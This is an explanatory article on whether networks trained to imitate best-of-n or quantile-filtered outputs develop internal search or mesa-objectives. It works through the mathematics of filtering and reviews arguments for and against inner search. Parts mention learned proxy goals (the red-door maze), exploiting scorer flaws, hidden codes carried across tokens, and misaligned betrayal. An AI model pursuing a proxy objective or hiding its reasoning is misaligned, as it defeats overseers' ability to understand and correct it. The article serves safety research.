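# Whether imitating filtered outputs teaches a network internal goal-directed search

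## Filtering, imitation and what counts as search inside a network

One common way to improve a language model is to have it write many answers to each question, keep the answers that score well on some test, and train a network to reproduce them. The training step is plain imitation, in which the training program adjusts the network's weights to make each kept answer more probable given its question. The training data include the kept answers but no information about how they were selected.

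Researchers disagree about what a network learns from such data. It may learn a direct mapping from questions to good answers, made up of many rules about what tends to go where. Or it may learn the standard that the test applies and, on each new question, compare several possible answers against that standard before producing one. In that case the network runs its own goal-directed search. Both kinds of network can give the same answers to familiar questions but different answers to unfamiliar ones, which is why the distinction interests people who work on AI safety.

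### The filtering procedure

A language model that answers school mathematics problems might write 16 answers to one problem. The answers differ because the model picks each next piece of text at random according to a set of probabilities. A scorer then rates all 16. The scorer may be a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an answer) or a program that checks the final number. Engineers save the highest-scoring answer and discard the other 15. After repeating this for several thousand problems, they train a network on the saved answers.

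The *base distribution* is the distribution of answers that the original model produces before filtering. The *criterion* is the score or rule used to decide which answers to keep. The *filtered outputs* are the answers that are kept, and the *student* is the network that learns to reproduce them. The student usually starts as a copy of the original model. *Best-of-n* means drawing n outputs from the base distribution and keeping the highest-scoring one. The example uses best-of-16.

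Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers refine language models, calls the whole procedure rejection sampling, after an older statistical technique for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the fuller name, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and gives 4 to 64 answers per prompt as typical. Lambert reports that successful uses have generated 10 to 30 or more per prompt, and says the method is among the most widely used and least documented in its area. The last step minimises the same loss as ordinary instruction tuning, which depends on how probable the student makes each successive piece of the kept answer and does not include the scores.

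Filtering can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall, and the choice changes the student's training data. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt yields five training examples, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall yields two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth, so the student would learn nothing from the prompt on which the model did worst, never scoring above 0.6.

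A *quantilizer* samples at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by the criterion, so a 0.1-quantilizer samples from the best tenth. When q is 1, it reproduces the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches outright optimization. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before filtering. This limit is useful when the criterion has flaws, because a rare output that exploits a flaw stays fairly rare.

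Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, built quantilizers by training networks to imitate filtered human demonstrations, rather than filtered samples from a model. Small networks learned to copy the top-ranked attempts at two simulated control tasks, and a larger one did the same for a pinball video game. When the task was to make a one-legged robot hop, the network that copied the top 1 per cent of attempts did much better than the network that copied all of them. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Carey measured only performance, so the results don't show what any of these networks computed.

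### Why anyone trains a student

A company could use best-of-n without training a student by running the 16 samples and the scorer for every user request, but it would then pay for 16 answers to deliver one. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed training a model to match the best-of-n distribution so that it would need only one sample per answer.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial mental-health chatbot, Ash, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. Their scorer estimated how users would behave after each candidate reply, including whether they would return on later days. Generating several replies and choosing among them multiplied cost and delay. It also ruled out live voice, because the scorer needs complete replies and the chatbot could not start speaking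 until it had finished several. So they trained the scorer's preferences into the model's weights.

Zhu and colleagues compared predicted user retention in simulated conversations. Plain imitation of the winning replies, the version closest to the mathematics example, scored lower than the selection procedure it copied. Methods that also showed the student a losing reply beside each winner, and kept the student close to the original model, scored higher than the procedure. But selection made simulated users agree with the chatbot more often, while agreement fell in every trained model where it changed at all. A student can therefore match or beat a filter on predicted retention and still have learned something other than the filter's preferences.

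### Direct and amortized optimization

Training a student moves the computation needed to find good answers from when it is used to when it is trained. This is called *amortized optimization*, which means learning a direct mapping from problems to good solutions, so that no optimization runs on a new problem. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the name to statisticians who borrowed the accounting term for spreading out a cost. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

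*Direct optimization*, by contrast, works out a good answer afresh for each problem. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, gives the example of a game program that, on each turn, builds a tree of possible moves and replies. With more computing time, the program can look deeper and play better. A network that has learned to map positions straight to moves gets no such benefit, and in an unfamiliar position it depends on how well its training generalizes. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe the same tradeoff for robots. A learned policy can act after one pass through a network, but it is tied to one reward. A planner needs more computation for each decision, but it can handle a new goal or obstacle without retraining.

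Amos also distinguishes fully amortized models, which have no access to the objective while they run, from semi-amortized models, which do and typically use it to improve a draft solution over several steps. Viewed from outside, the mathematics student is fully amortized, because it has no access to the scorer after training. But its weights might encode a version of the scoring criterion that it uses while solving problems. Millidge asks whether amortized training will tend to produce direct optimizers somewhere within the network, since solving some problems directly may be the best way to get the right answer.

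*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The training algorithm is the base optimizer. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is usually called by the paper's term, *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective.

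On this definition, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system searches internally. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization, because a human designer did the optimizing beforehand. In the mathematics example, two searches certainly take place, one when the scorer picks from 16 answers and one when the training algorithm looks for better weights. Both happen outside the student and end before anyone uses it. The dispute is over whether the student also runs a search of its own on each new problem.

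### What counts as a search

Most of the confusion comes from the word "search". *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a response to the definition of a mesa-optimizer, argues that "optimization" covers two different things. A selection process can try many options, gets feedback on the quality of each, and then outputs one. The simplest example is a filter. A control process gets only one path through the world and has to steer along it. For example, a heat-seeking missile adjusts its fins as the signal shifts, and it flies only once. One kind of process can contain the other. A chess program is a controller because it plays each game only once, but it chooses each move by examining many alternatives.

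Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses "search" to mean what Demski calls selection, a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best. Under this definition, a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers.

*What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) instead defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition leaves open how the plan is found. Someone planning a trip to the shops notices that their calendar is tight, finds a free hour, and then picks a nearby shop, without imagining dozens of complete trips and ranking them. Wentworth counts this as search because the same ability would work for a different errand, a property he calls retargetability.

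Some familiar procedures fall as follows.

| Procedure | Does it evaluate candidates and return the best? | Does it accept a broad range of goals and return a solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No. It retrieves a stored answer. | No, if its entries cover only a few kinds of problem. |
| Thermostat | No. It compares the room with a set temperature and reacts. | No. The temperature setting can change but the kind of problem cannot. |
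| A*, a route-finding algorithm | Yes. It scores many partial routes. | Yes. It accepts any start and end point in a network of roads. |
| Gradient descent | Yes. It moves through a long series of candidate points, using feedback on each. | Yes. It accepts a very wide class of objectives. |

The two definitions agree on all four cases, so any disagreement must come from harder ones. One commenter objected that Wentworth's definition includes lookup tables, and indeed every way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out small tables, but whether a method counts as search then depends on how wide a range of problems "broad" requires. Vendrov raised Gauss-Jordan elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, which computes the solution directly without considering wrong ones. He found it strange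 to call this search, though Wentworth's wording appears to include it. Gradient descent is also a less clear case when it runs inside a network. Vendrov would not call an algorithm very search-like if it took five gradient steps through a billion-dimensional space and then acted, because whatever set the starting point would have done nearly all the work of finding a solution.

The narrower meaning is more useful for studying a network trained to imitate filtered outputs. A network trained on only one criterion might compare candidates extensively by that criterion but be unable to use any other, and Wentworth's definition would exclude it. Here, *internal search* therefore means a computation inside the network that evaluates several candidates against a criterion and uses the evaluations to determine the output. A *heuristic* is a learned rule that maps features of the input to an output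 without comparing candidates.

*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay on how one might detect search inside a network, points out that a network could search over constraints or abstract features of a solution rather than complete answers. An experimenter who looked only for complete answers would miss this kind of search.

### Scoring well, representing the criterion, comparing candidates

Suppose the mathematics student's single answers now score about as well as the best of 16 used to. Anyone can confirm this by running the scorer, but the scorer measures only outputs. Good outputs don't show that the network searches internally, since a bottle cap also does its job of keeping liquid in a bottle without any search.

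Suppose also that researchers train a *probe*, a small model that reads a quantity from a network's internal activations, and that the probe can predict an answer's score when the student is halfway through writing it. The student then appears to represent the criterion, or at least something correlated with it. *Searching for Search* discusses probes that read "king safety" from the chess network AlphaZero, and notes that they might instead have been detecting the number of pieces on the board. Even if the student does represent the criterion, it could use that representation for something other than search. A low predicted score might make its next sentence more hesitant, without the student evaluating any alternatives.

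Internal search requires more than scoring well or representing the criterion. The student network has to form at least two candidates and apply its representation of the criterion to each, and its output must depend on the results. High scores alone are not evidence of this, since good heuristics would also produce them. A successful probe is only weak evidence, because it shows that information is present but not whether or how the network uses it.

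### What depends on the answer

A network that searches can pursue its objective in situations the filter never covered. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects. Its navigation skill would then have carried over to the new maze, but the objective it learned would be only a proxy for reaching doors. A network trained to imitate filtered answers could go wrong in the same way if it had learned to search for whatever the scorer rewarded. It might then find high-scoring answers that the base distribution almost never produced and the filter never judged.

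Millidge expects amortized systems to be safer in this respect, because their behaviour in new situations is likely to stay near what they did before, while a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart from its past behaviour without limit. The distinction may be less sharp than that. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Demski thinks a pure controller could also be severely misaligned, though without planning its betrayal in advance. Vendrov doubts that training favours internal search. He expects that AlphaZero's policy network, which proposes moves and learns by imitating the results of a tree search, does no search itself, but he allows that it might generalize badly in the ways a search does because it learned from one.

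## What the filtered outputs tell the student about the filter

The student never sees scores or rejected outputs, so it can learn about the criterion only from which outputs appear in the training data and how often. For best-of-n and for quantilizers, the amount of information this provides can be calculated exactly. The formulas below assume a student that reproduces the filtered distribution perfectly. They don't describe how a network might compute the right probabilities.

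### How each filter reshapes the base distribution

Take a single prompt, and suppose that no two different outputs have the same score. Let base(y) be the probability that the original model writes output y. Let F(y) be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than y, so that an output at the 90th percentile has F = 0.9. Best-of-n returns y when one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws could be y, and each of the others falls below it with probability F(y), which gives

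best(y) = n × base(y) × F(y)^(n−1).

With n = 16, the very best outputs become 16 times as likely as before. An output at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The likelihood stays the same near the 83rd percentile.

The formula assumes that scores vary continuously, so that two draws never coincide. A language model can write the same text twice, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give the version that allows for this. Let G(y) be the share of the base distribution that scores strictly below y. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all n score strictly lower with probability G(y)^n. The difference is the probability that y wins:

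best(y) = F(y)^n − G(y)^n.

Sessa and colleagues derived an equivalent expression, the base probability times F^(n−1) times a correction between 1 and n. If a good output is one the model rarely writes, as is nearly always true of long answers, the correction is close to n and the simpler formula is accurate.

The usual measure of how far a filter moves the distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over filtered outputs, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which filtering changed each output's probability, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n the factor is n F^(n−1), whose logarithm is ln n + (n−1) ln F. The percentile of the best of n draws has density n F^(n−1) between 0 and 1, and under that density ln F averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

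ln n − (n−1)/n,

or 1.84 nats at n = 16. Dai and Du note that this is exact for continuous scores and an upper limit otherwise.

A quantilizer has a simpler formula. Its target distribution is base(y)/q above the threshold and zero below it. Every surviving output becomes exactly 1/q times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/q), or 2.77 nats at q = 1/16. In *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of filter to recorded actions in simulated control tasks. Their method estimates the value of each action, drops those below a chosen quantile and trains a network to imitate the rest.

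Neither filter makes any output more than 16 times as likely at these settings. The quantilizer shifts the distribution more because it applies the full factor to every output it keeps, while best-of-16 applies it only at the very top. The average kept output is at about the 97th percentile for the quantilizer and the 94th for best-of-16. A stricter threshold also leaves the student less data to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that a quantile of 0.9 keeps about a tenth of the data, and they prove a bound in which the gain from imitating better actions trades off against the error from having fewer actions to imitate.

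### A target shared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty of β times the student's KL divergence from the base distribution. The optimal distribution under this objective is proportional to base(y) × exp(reward(y)/β). If the reward is ln F(y) and β is 1/(n−1), the exponential becomes F(y)^(n−1). Normalising the probabilities supplies a factor of n, which gives the best-of-n distribution. Sessa and colleagues derived this equivalence, with a small extra term in the reward for repeated outputs. A student that imitates best-of-16 answers perfectly therefore has the same output probabilities as one trained by reinforcement learning to the optimum for reward ln F with β = 1/15.

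This reward depends only on rank. If the scorer multiplied all its scores by 100, or squared a set of positive scores, the same answers would win and the student would receive the same data. The student therefore can't learn from the data how much higher one answer scored than another. The logarithm is much steeper at the bottom: moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th raises ln F by 3.9, while going from the 50th to the 99th raises it by 0.68. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n mainly discourages bad outputs. They conjecture that this, together with the dependence on rank alone, makes a flawed scorer harder to exploit.

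*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that when a filter passes or fails each output, imitating the kept outputs maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. That objective is the student's pass rate, which equals the average of the ratio student(y)/base(y) over the base model's outputs, with failures counted as zero. Any positive ratio x is at least 1 + ln x. Replacing the ratio with this lower bound gives an expression that depends on the student only through the average log-probability of the kept outputs, which is what imitation maximises. The bound is tight when the student matches the base model and loosens as the two diverge.

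Real students only approximate the shared target, and imitation and reinforcement learning err in different directions. Dai and Du explain that an imitating student that cannot match the filtered distribution tends to spread its probability over everything in the data, and may put some on outputs that would have failed. Reinforcement learning tends to avoid failures but may drop some good outputs. Sessa and colleagues compared the two on text summarisation with n = 8. Students trained only on the kept samples reached lower score percentiles than those whose training included the reinforcement-learning term, so plain imitation can fall measurably short of the distribution it copies.

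### Repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the procedure, using the student as the new base model. If each student matches the filtered distribution exactly, the share of outputs scoring no higher than y is F(y)^n after one round and (F(y)^n)^n, or F(y)^(n²), after two. So k exact rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^k, and four rounds of best-of-2 select as strongly as best-of-16. Sessa and colleagues use this in the iterative version of their method, which keeps n small because sampling from a large best-of-n takes too much compute.

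Selection pressure therefore grows very quickly with each round. Suppose the best possible output has a base probability of one in a million. Five exact rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,048,576 draws, which would raise that output's probability to about 65 per cent. A real student would probably never reach that level, because an output absent from every round's samples can gain probability only through generalization from other outputs.

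*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n, repeated exactly, converges to an equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player chooses a distribution over outputs and receives the logarithm of the chance that its output scores at least as well as its opponent's. At this equilibrium, all the probability is on the top-scoring outputs among those the base model can produce. If each round also mixes in some of the original base distribution, the process converges to an equilibrium of a version of the game with a penalty for moving away from the base. How strongly a criterion has shaped a student therefore depends on n, the number of rounds and any such mixing.

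### Recovering the criterion from the probabilities

Suppose an observer can look up the probability of any output under both the base model and an ideal student. For best-of-n with continuous scores, the ratio of student to base probability is n F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of base outputs that score at or below the given output. An observer who knows n can solve for F, which is the output's exact percentile. With discrete scores, the ratio is (F^n − G^n)/(F − G), where G is the fraction that score strictly below the output. This is the average slope of x^n between G and F. Because the curve gets steeper as x increases, a higher-scoring output always has a higher ratio, and the observer can still recover the ranking.

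Pukdee and colleagues proved this while studying a different learner, a reward model trained on pairs of answers. In the simplest case, each pair consists of a best-of-n winner and an answer drawn independently from the base distribution. With unlimited data, the model's score converges to the logarithm of the same ratio, plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Because of this constant, the ranking holds only within a prompt. Best-of-16 keeps an answer even when all 16 attempts are wrong, and the student can't tell from the probabilities whether the winner for one prompt was better than the winner for another.

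An observer learns much less from a quantilizer. The ratio of an output's probability after filtering to its probability before is 1/q if it passes and zero if it fails, so the observer learns where the threshold is but not how outputs rank on either side of it.

With finite data, the student can recover even the best-of-n ranking only imprecisely. With n = 16, the winner scores below the median on average only once in 65,536 prompts, so a training set of several thousand answers will usually contain no information about which below-median answers are worse than others. Near the top, the ratio is only about 16 per cent higher at the 99th percentile than at the 98th. Pukdee and colleagues find that the gap between two answers grows with the share of the base distribution that lies between them. They also find that a larger n makes each comparison more informative but concentrates the comparisons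 on a narrower range of answers.

### Writing one token at a time

The filter evaluates complete outputs, but a language model has to choose each *token*, a short piece of text, before the later ones exist. An ideal student must therefore reproduce the filter's preference among complete outputs through its choices of individual tokens.

Let w(y) be the filtered probability of a complete output y divided by its base probability. The *continuation value* V of a prefix is the average of w over the base model's possible completions of that prefix, weighted by their probability. It measures how strongly the filter favours, on average, outputs that begin with that prefix, relative to the average output. For the empty prefix, V = 1.

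The probability that a filtered output starts with a given prefix is the sum of the filtered probabilities of all its completions. Each of those is a base probability times w, so the sum equals base(prefix) × V(prefix). The probability of the next token t is the probability of the longer prefix divided by that of the shorter one:

ideal(t given prefix) = base(t given prefix) × V(prefix + t) / V(prefix).

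If a token raises the continuation value by some factor, the student should raise that token's probability by the same factor. With a pass/fail filter, the continuation value is proportional to the base model's chance of going on to pass. Suppose the base model would solve a mathematics problem 20 per cent of the time from a certain point, and 30 per cent of the time if it writes a particular token next. The ideal student then writes that token 1.5 times as often as the base model does.

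Dai and Du derive this formula for any filter that reweights complete outputs, and point out that computing V exactly is intractable because it sums over every possible completion. Engineers who steer a model token by token use approximations of V, such as a separate network that scores partial solutions. The student has to approximate V, or at least its ratios, from finished answers.

Filtering complete outputs also differs from making each token choice more selective, because the correct choice of token depends on what comes later. In one of Dai and Du's examples, a model starts with token A 40 per cent of the time and always finishes the same way. It starts with B 60 per cent of the time and then picks equally among three endings, so each complete output starting with B has probability 0.2. If a selection procedure reweights complete outputs in proportion to their own probability, the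 weights are 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, and A becomes the more likely first token. Applying the same rule to the first token alone gives weights of 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so B remains more likely.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that models that score complete sequences and models that predict one token at a time can be translated exactly into each other. Each next-token score in the translation includes a term that summarises all possible continuations. Predicting one token at a time therefore does not prevent a student from expressing preferences about complete outputs without loss. However, the translation is between mathematical functions and does not specify how a network computes the scores.

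### Four strings and two programs

In a small example, a base model writes one of four two-letter strings, AA, BA, AB or BB, with equal probability. The criterion ranks them in that order, with AA best. Best-of-2 draws two strings, possibly the same one twice, and keeps the better one.

| String | F | Probability under best-of-2 | Ratio to base | Probability under a quantilizer with q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
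| AA | 1 | 7/16 | 7/4 | 1/2 |
| BA | 3/4 | 5/16 | 5/4 | 1/2 |
| AB | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/4 | 0 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0 |

Under best-of-2, the first letter is A with probability 7/16 + 3/16 = 5/8. Continuation values give the same answer. The two strings that start with A have ratios of 7/4 and 3/4, which average 5/4, and the base probability of A is 1/2, so the ideal probability is 1/2 × 5/4 = 5/8. The second letter is then A with probability 7/10 after an A and 5/6 after a B. With the quantilizer, one string beginning with each letter survives, so the first letter is still A with probability 1/2, and the second letter is always A. The quantilizer's outputs would not show a student that the criterion prefers AA to BA.

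Two programs could serve as the student of best-of-2, and both write A first with probability 5/8. One is a lookup table that stores three numbers, 5/8, 7/10 and 5/6, and reads off whichever applies. The other performs an internal search. It stores the ranking and, before writing the first letter, lists all four strings, works out each one's chance of winning from its rank, and adds up the chances of those that start with A.

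The training loss is the average negative log-probability of the kept strings. Both programs have a loss of 1.21 nats per string, the lowest any student can reach, compared with 1.39 for the base model. The loss depends only on the probabilities a program outputs, so more strings from the same filter would never distinguish the two programs. If training favors one, the reason must be something other than the loss, such as which program the training algorithm finds more easily or which one fits in the network.

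If someone changed the ranking, the search program would need only the new ranking, while the table would need new numbers worked out in advance. Both programs become impractical for longer strings. For strings of 20 letters, the table needs more than a million entries, and the search program has to evaluate more than a million strings before it writes the first letter. A language model's answers are far longer, and a network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it must use an approximation, perhaps a compressed table of rules or a search over a few promising candidates.

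### Imitation as a way of learning rewards

Some researchers argue that imitation already amounts to learning the criterion. They draw on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that the ordinary fine-tuning loss is equivalent to the objective of one such method, provided that later tokens count as much as earlier ones and the method adds no extra penalty on the reward. The proof treats the raw score that the network gives each possible next token as an estimate of the total reward to come. The log-probability of a token is that score minus a term that depends only on the text so far. Over a complete answer, these extra terms cancel in pairs, which leaves the fine-tuning loss.

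To turn this into a usable reward, Li and colleagues saved a copy of each model halfway through fine-tuning. They scored every token by its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy. In one example they altered a correct wage calculation so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little on most other tokens.

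They then used this reward to train four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters further with reinforcement learning, on the same 100,000 training prompts. On three sets of test prompts, GPT-4o preferred the new models' answers to the fine-tuned models' in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half. When they used the log-probability alone, without subtracting the halfway copy's, the figure fell to between 40 and 51 per cent. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without the subtraction an answer can score well just by being short.

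The fine-tuned models' probabilities evidently contained information that could improve the models further. But the training answers came from a general collection of demonstrations written by language models, and had not been ranked against alternatives by any known criterion. Without a true reward to compare with the recovered one, the experiment cannot show whether a student trained on filtered outputs would accurately encode the filter's criterion.

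*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the same relationship as a matter of degree. It adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that ties together the network's scores for successive tokens, as a consistent reward would. It treats ordinary fine-tuning as the case without this term. Models trained with the term kept more variety in their outputs while performing well on the task.

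In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct a known reward from the behaviour of models trained on it. They used reinforcement learning, rather than imitation, to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. To reconstruct the reward, they trained a scoring layer to rate the trained models' outputs above those of the original models. The reconstructed rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. They also used these rewards to train fresh models. The smaller one's probability of writing toxic text fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent, compared with a fall to 6.7 per cent under the original reward. When the original reinforcement learning had gone badly, reconstruction failed too, with accuracy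 of about 50 per cent for the smaller model.

The reconstruction did not give a unique answer. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 passes of training. Eight of these models classified the test sentences about equally well but scored them quite differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

### Why a recoverable reward need not be inside the network

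These results concern what an observer can calculate from a model's outputs. Li and colleagues' equivalence holds for anything that assigns probabilities to tokens, including the three-number lookup table. When the table generates AA, the first token contributes ln(5/4) and the second ln(7/5), each measured against the base model's probability of 1/2. Their sum is ln(7/4), the logarithm of the filter's preference for AA. An observer could recover the full ranking of the four strings this way, even though the table contains no ranking and never compares two strings. Similarly, someone could work out the phases of the moon from a tide table that lists only times and water heights.

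The calculation also uses information from outside the student. The observer subtracts one model's log-probabilities from another's, but a student doesn't necessarily keep a separate record of the base model's probabilities after training changes its weights. Joselowitz and colleagues built their scoring layer on the original language model's internal features and trained the layer themselves. Its success shows that those features can distinguish toxic from harmless text and that the trained model's outputs differ in that respect. A trained model that had only learned to avoid certain words could have produced the same outputs.

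A recovered reward also may not match the network's own objective. Many rewards predict the same token probabilities, because an observer can move credit from one token to another within an answer without changing which complete answers are best. A student that did search internally might use any of these rewards, or it might use estimated continuation values and have no separate measure of the quality of finished answers. An ideal student must correctly capture how much each token changes the continuation value. It could do so by estimating the value before and after several possible tokens and comparing the results, or by using heuristics.

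## The case that the student learns shortcuts and not a search

A student could estimate changes in continuation value with heuristics alone. A student that solves algebra problems might have learned thousands of rules, such as that isolating the unknown early tends to lead to a solution. It could apply these rules without ever comparing two ways of continuing. Some researchers think training usually produces something like this.

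Millidge and Vendrov doubt that training produces an internal search. Other critics argue that a trained network doesn't adopt the training signal, or an aim of its own, as a goal, which leaves open whether it searches. The arguments are mostly theoretical, and none is based on an experiment with a student trained on filtered outputs.

### Optimization that ends before the student runs

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to its problem, while an amortized optimizer would find the best possible estimate of the distribution that its training solutions came from. He gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain only people's guesses about what such a book might contain, so a better model of the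 data would write more realistic guesses.

On this account, a better mathematics student would match the best-of-16 distribution more closely but would not go beyond it. The training loss penalises a student that always writes the highest-scoring answer it can find, because the kept answers average about the 94th percentile and such a student would give almost no probability to most of them.

One commenter on the essay objected that any task can be described as modelling a distribution. Describing the student this way doesn't limit what it computes, and imitating the results of a search may itself require some searching. Another commenter pointed out that developers can use extra computation to produce more data. This applies to repeated rounds of filtering, where each student's samples become the next student's training data, so the outputs being imitated change each round.

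Millidge also argues from architecture. A language model makes one *forward pass* through its layers for each token. The number of layers is fixed, so the network can't keep going until it finds a good enough answer, or spend extra steps on a promising branch. Tree search normally does both. He therefore expects powerful mesa-optimizers to be hard to build inside a single pass, though he says larger networks or new designs could change this.

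A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions. The reply is partly convincing because internal search, as defined here, requires only two candidates. A layer does many calculations in parallel, so it could in principle score several continuations at once. The fixed number of layers is a much better argument against deep tree search than against a brief comparison of a few options.

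Millidge himself allows that direct optimizers could form within a single forward pass or across several. Language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt, and they may do so within a pass by running something like gradient descent across their layers. Across passes, each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the text can carry intermediate results, perhaps in a hidden code. He regards chain of thought as a basic form of direct optimization.

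Filtered answers often include written reasoning. If the base model sometimes tries two methods, checks both and drops one, and the filter tends to keep such answers, the student learns to write out a search. Part of the comparison of methods then takes place in readable text, and the student may not need to search within a single forward pass.

The essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) broadens Millidge's point. It separates behaviour that some process selected for its results, such as antibiotic resistance in bacteria, from behaviour guided by predictions of results, such as a hacker's plan for breaking into a system. Selected behaviour generalises worse to new situations. The essay classes AlphaZero's training of a policy on its own searches as a mixture of the two. Commenters objected that selection can produce predictors, particularly when conditions vary so much that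 no fixed set of responses works well. In filtered imitation, the filter selects among outputs, not networks, so a student that searches has an advantage only if searching helps it predict the outputs that pass.

### What a search costs

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training might favour search because a short search program can replace a long list of rules. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov replies that this holds only if the amount of computation doesn't matter.

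The standard measure of a program's simplicity is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that does the same job. This measure ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is far too slow for long lists. A program that tries every option and keeps the best is also short, and too slow when there are many options. Human programmers usually prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov thinks this habit leads people to expect searches inside networks too.

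Engineers fix a network's computing budget before training starts. In Vendrov's illustration, the network gets 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answers within those limits. A network that evaluates 100 candidates separately can use only about a hundredth of its budget on each, while a network that applies a heuristic can use all of it on one answer. A shorter program doesn't free up any of the budget, because the network has the same number of weights whatever it computes.

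Vendrov accepts that very large networks tend to learn simple solutions, but he thinks the relevant kind of simplicity is a low norm (roughly, small weights) rather than a short description. He writes that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings, but that a search is much less likely than people commonly believe.

If the student starts as a copy of the base model, learning to search can reduce its loss by at most the KL divergence between the filtered and base distributions, which is 1.84 nats per answer for best-of-16. Over a 300-token answer, that is about 0.006 nats per token, and heuristics would probably achieve some of that reduction more easily. But the student has little else to learn from these data, so the small reduction doesn't prove that training is too weak to build a search.

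One commenter defended the claim that training favours short descriptions. Gradient descent starts from random weights, and simple behaviours may correspond to more settings of the weights than complicated ones, so training would tend to find them first. Vendrov answered with the example of a network that consists of a single square matrix. Almost every such matrix takes as many numbers to describe as it contains, so there is almost no pressure towards a shorter description. His example shows that the commenter's argument needs further assumptions, but not whether the argument holds for large networks, in which many different settings produce the same behaviour.

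*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how learning trades accuracy against complexity in an idealised form of reinforcement learning. The theory measures a policy's complexity by the geometry of the regret function, where regret is the reward lost by not acting optimally, and it predicts that learning starts with simple policies. This supports the idea that training favours some kind of simplicity. But this measure of complexity differs from program length, so the result doesn't show whether a search would count as simpler than a large set of heuristics.

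Vendrov allows that training could favour search in some cases. A randomly generated maze has few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so a network loses little by using its computation for search instead, and a preference for simplicity could then favour search. Evolution also favours short descriptions because the genome is small, and future training methods might do the same if they had to send updates over slow connections. His argument concerns only search, so a network might still represent a desired outcome and steer towards it, as a thermostat does with temperature.

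The maze exception suggests that the filtering criterion matters. Politeness has many surface signs that a student could learn as heuristics. It is harder to tell from such signs whether a long proof is correct, so a search might be more useful there.

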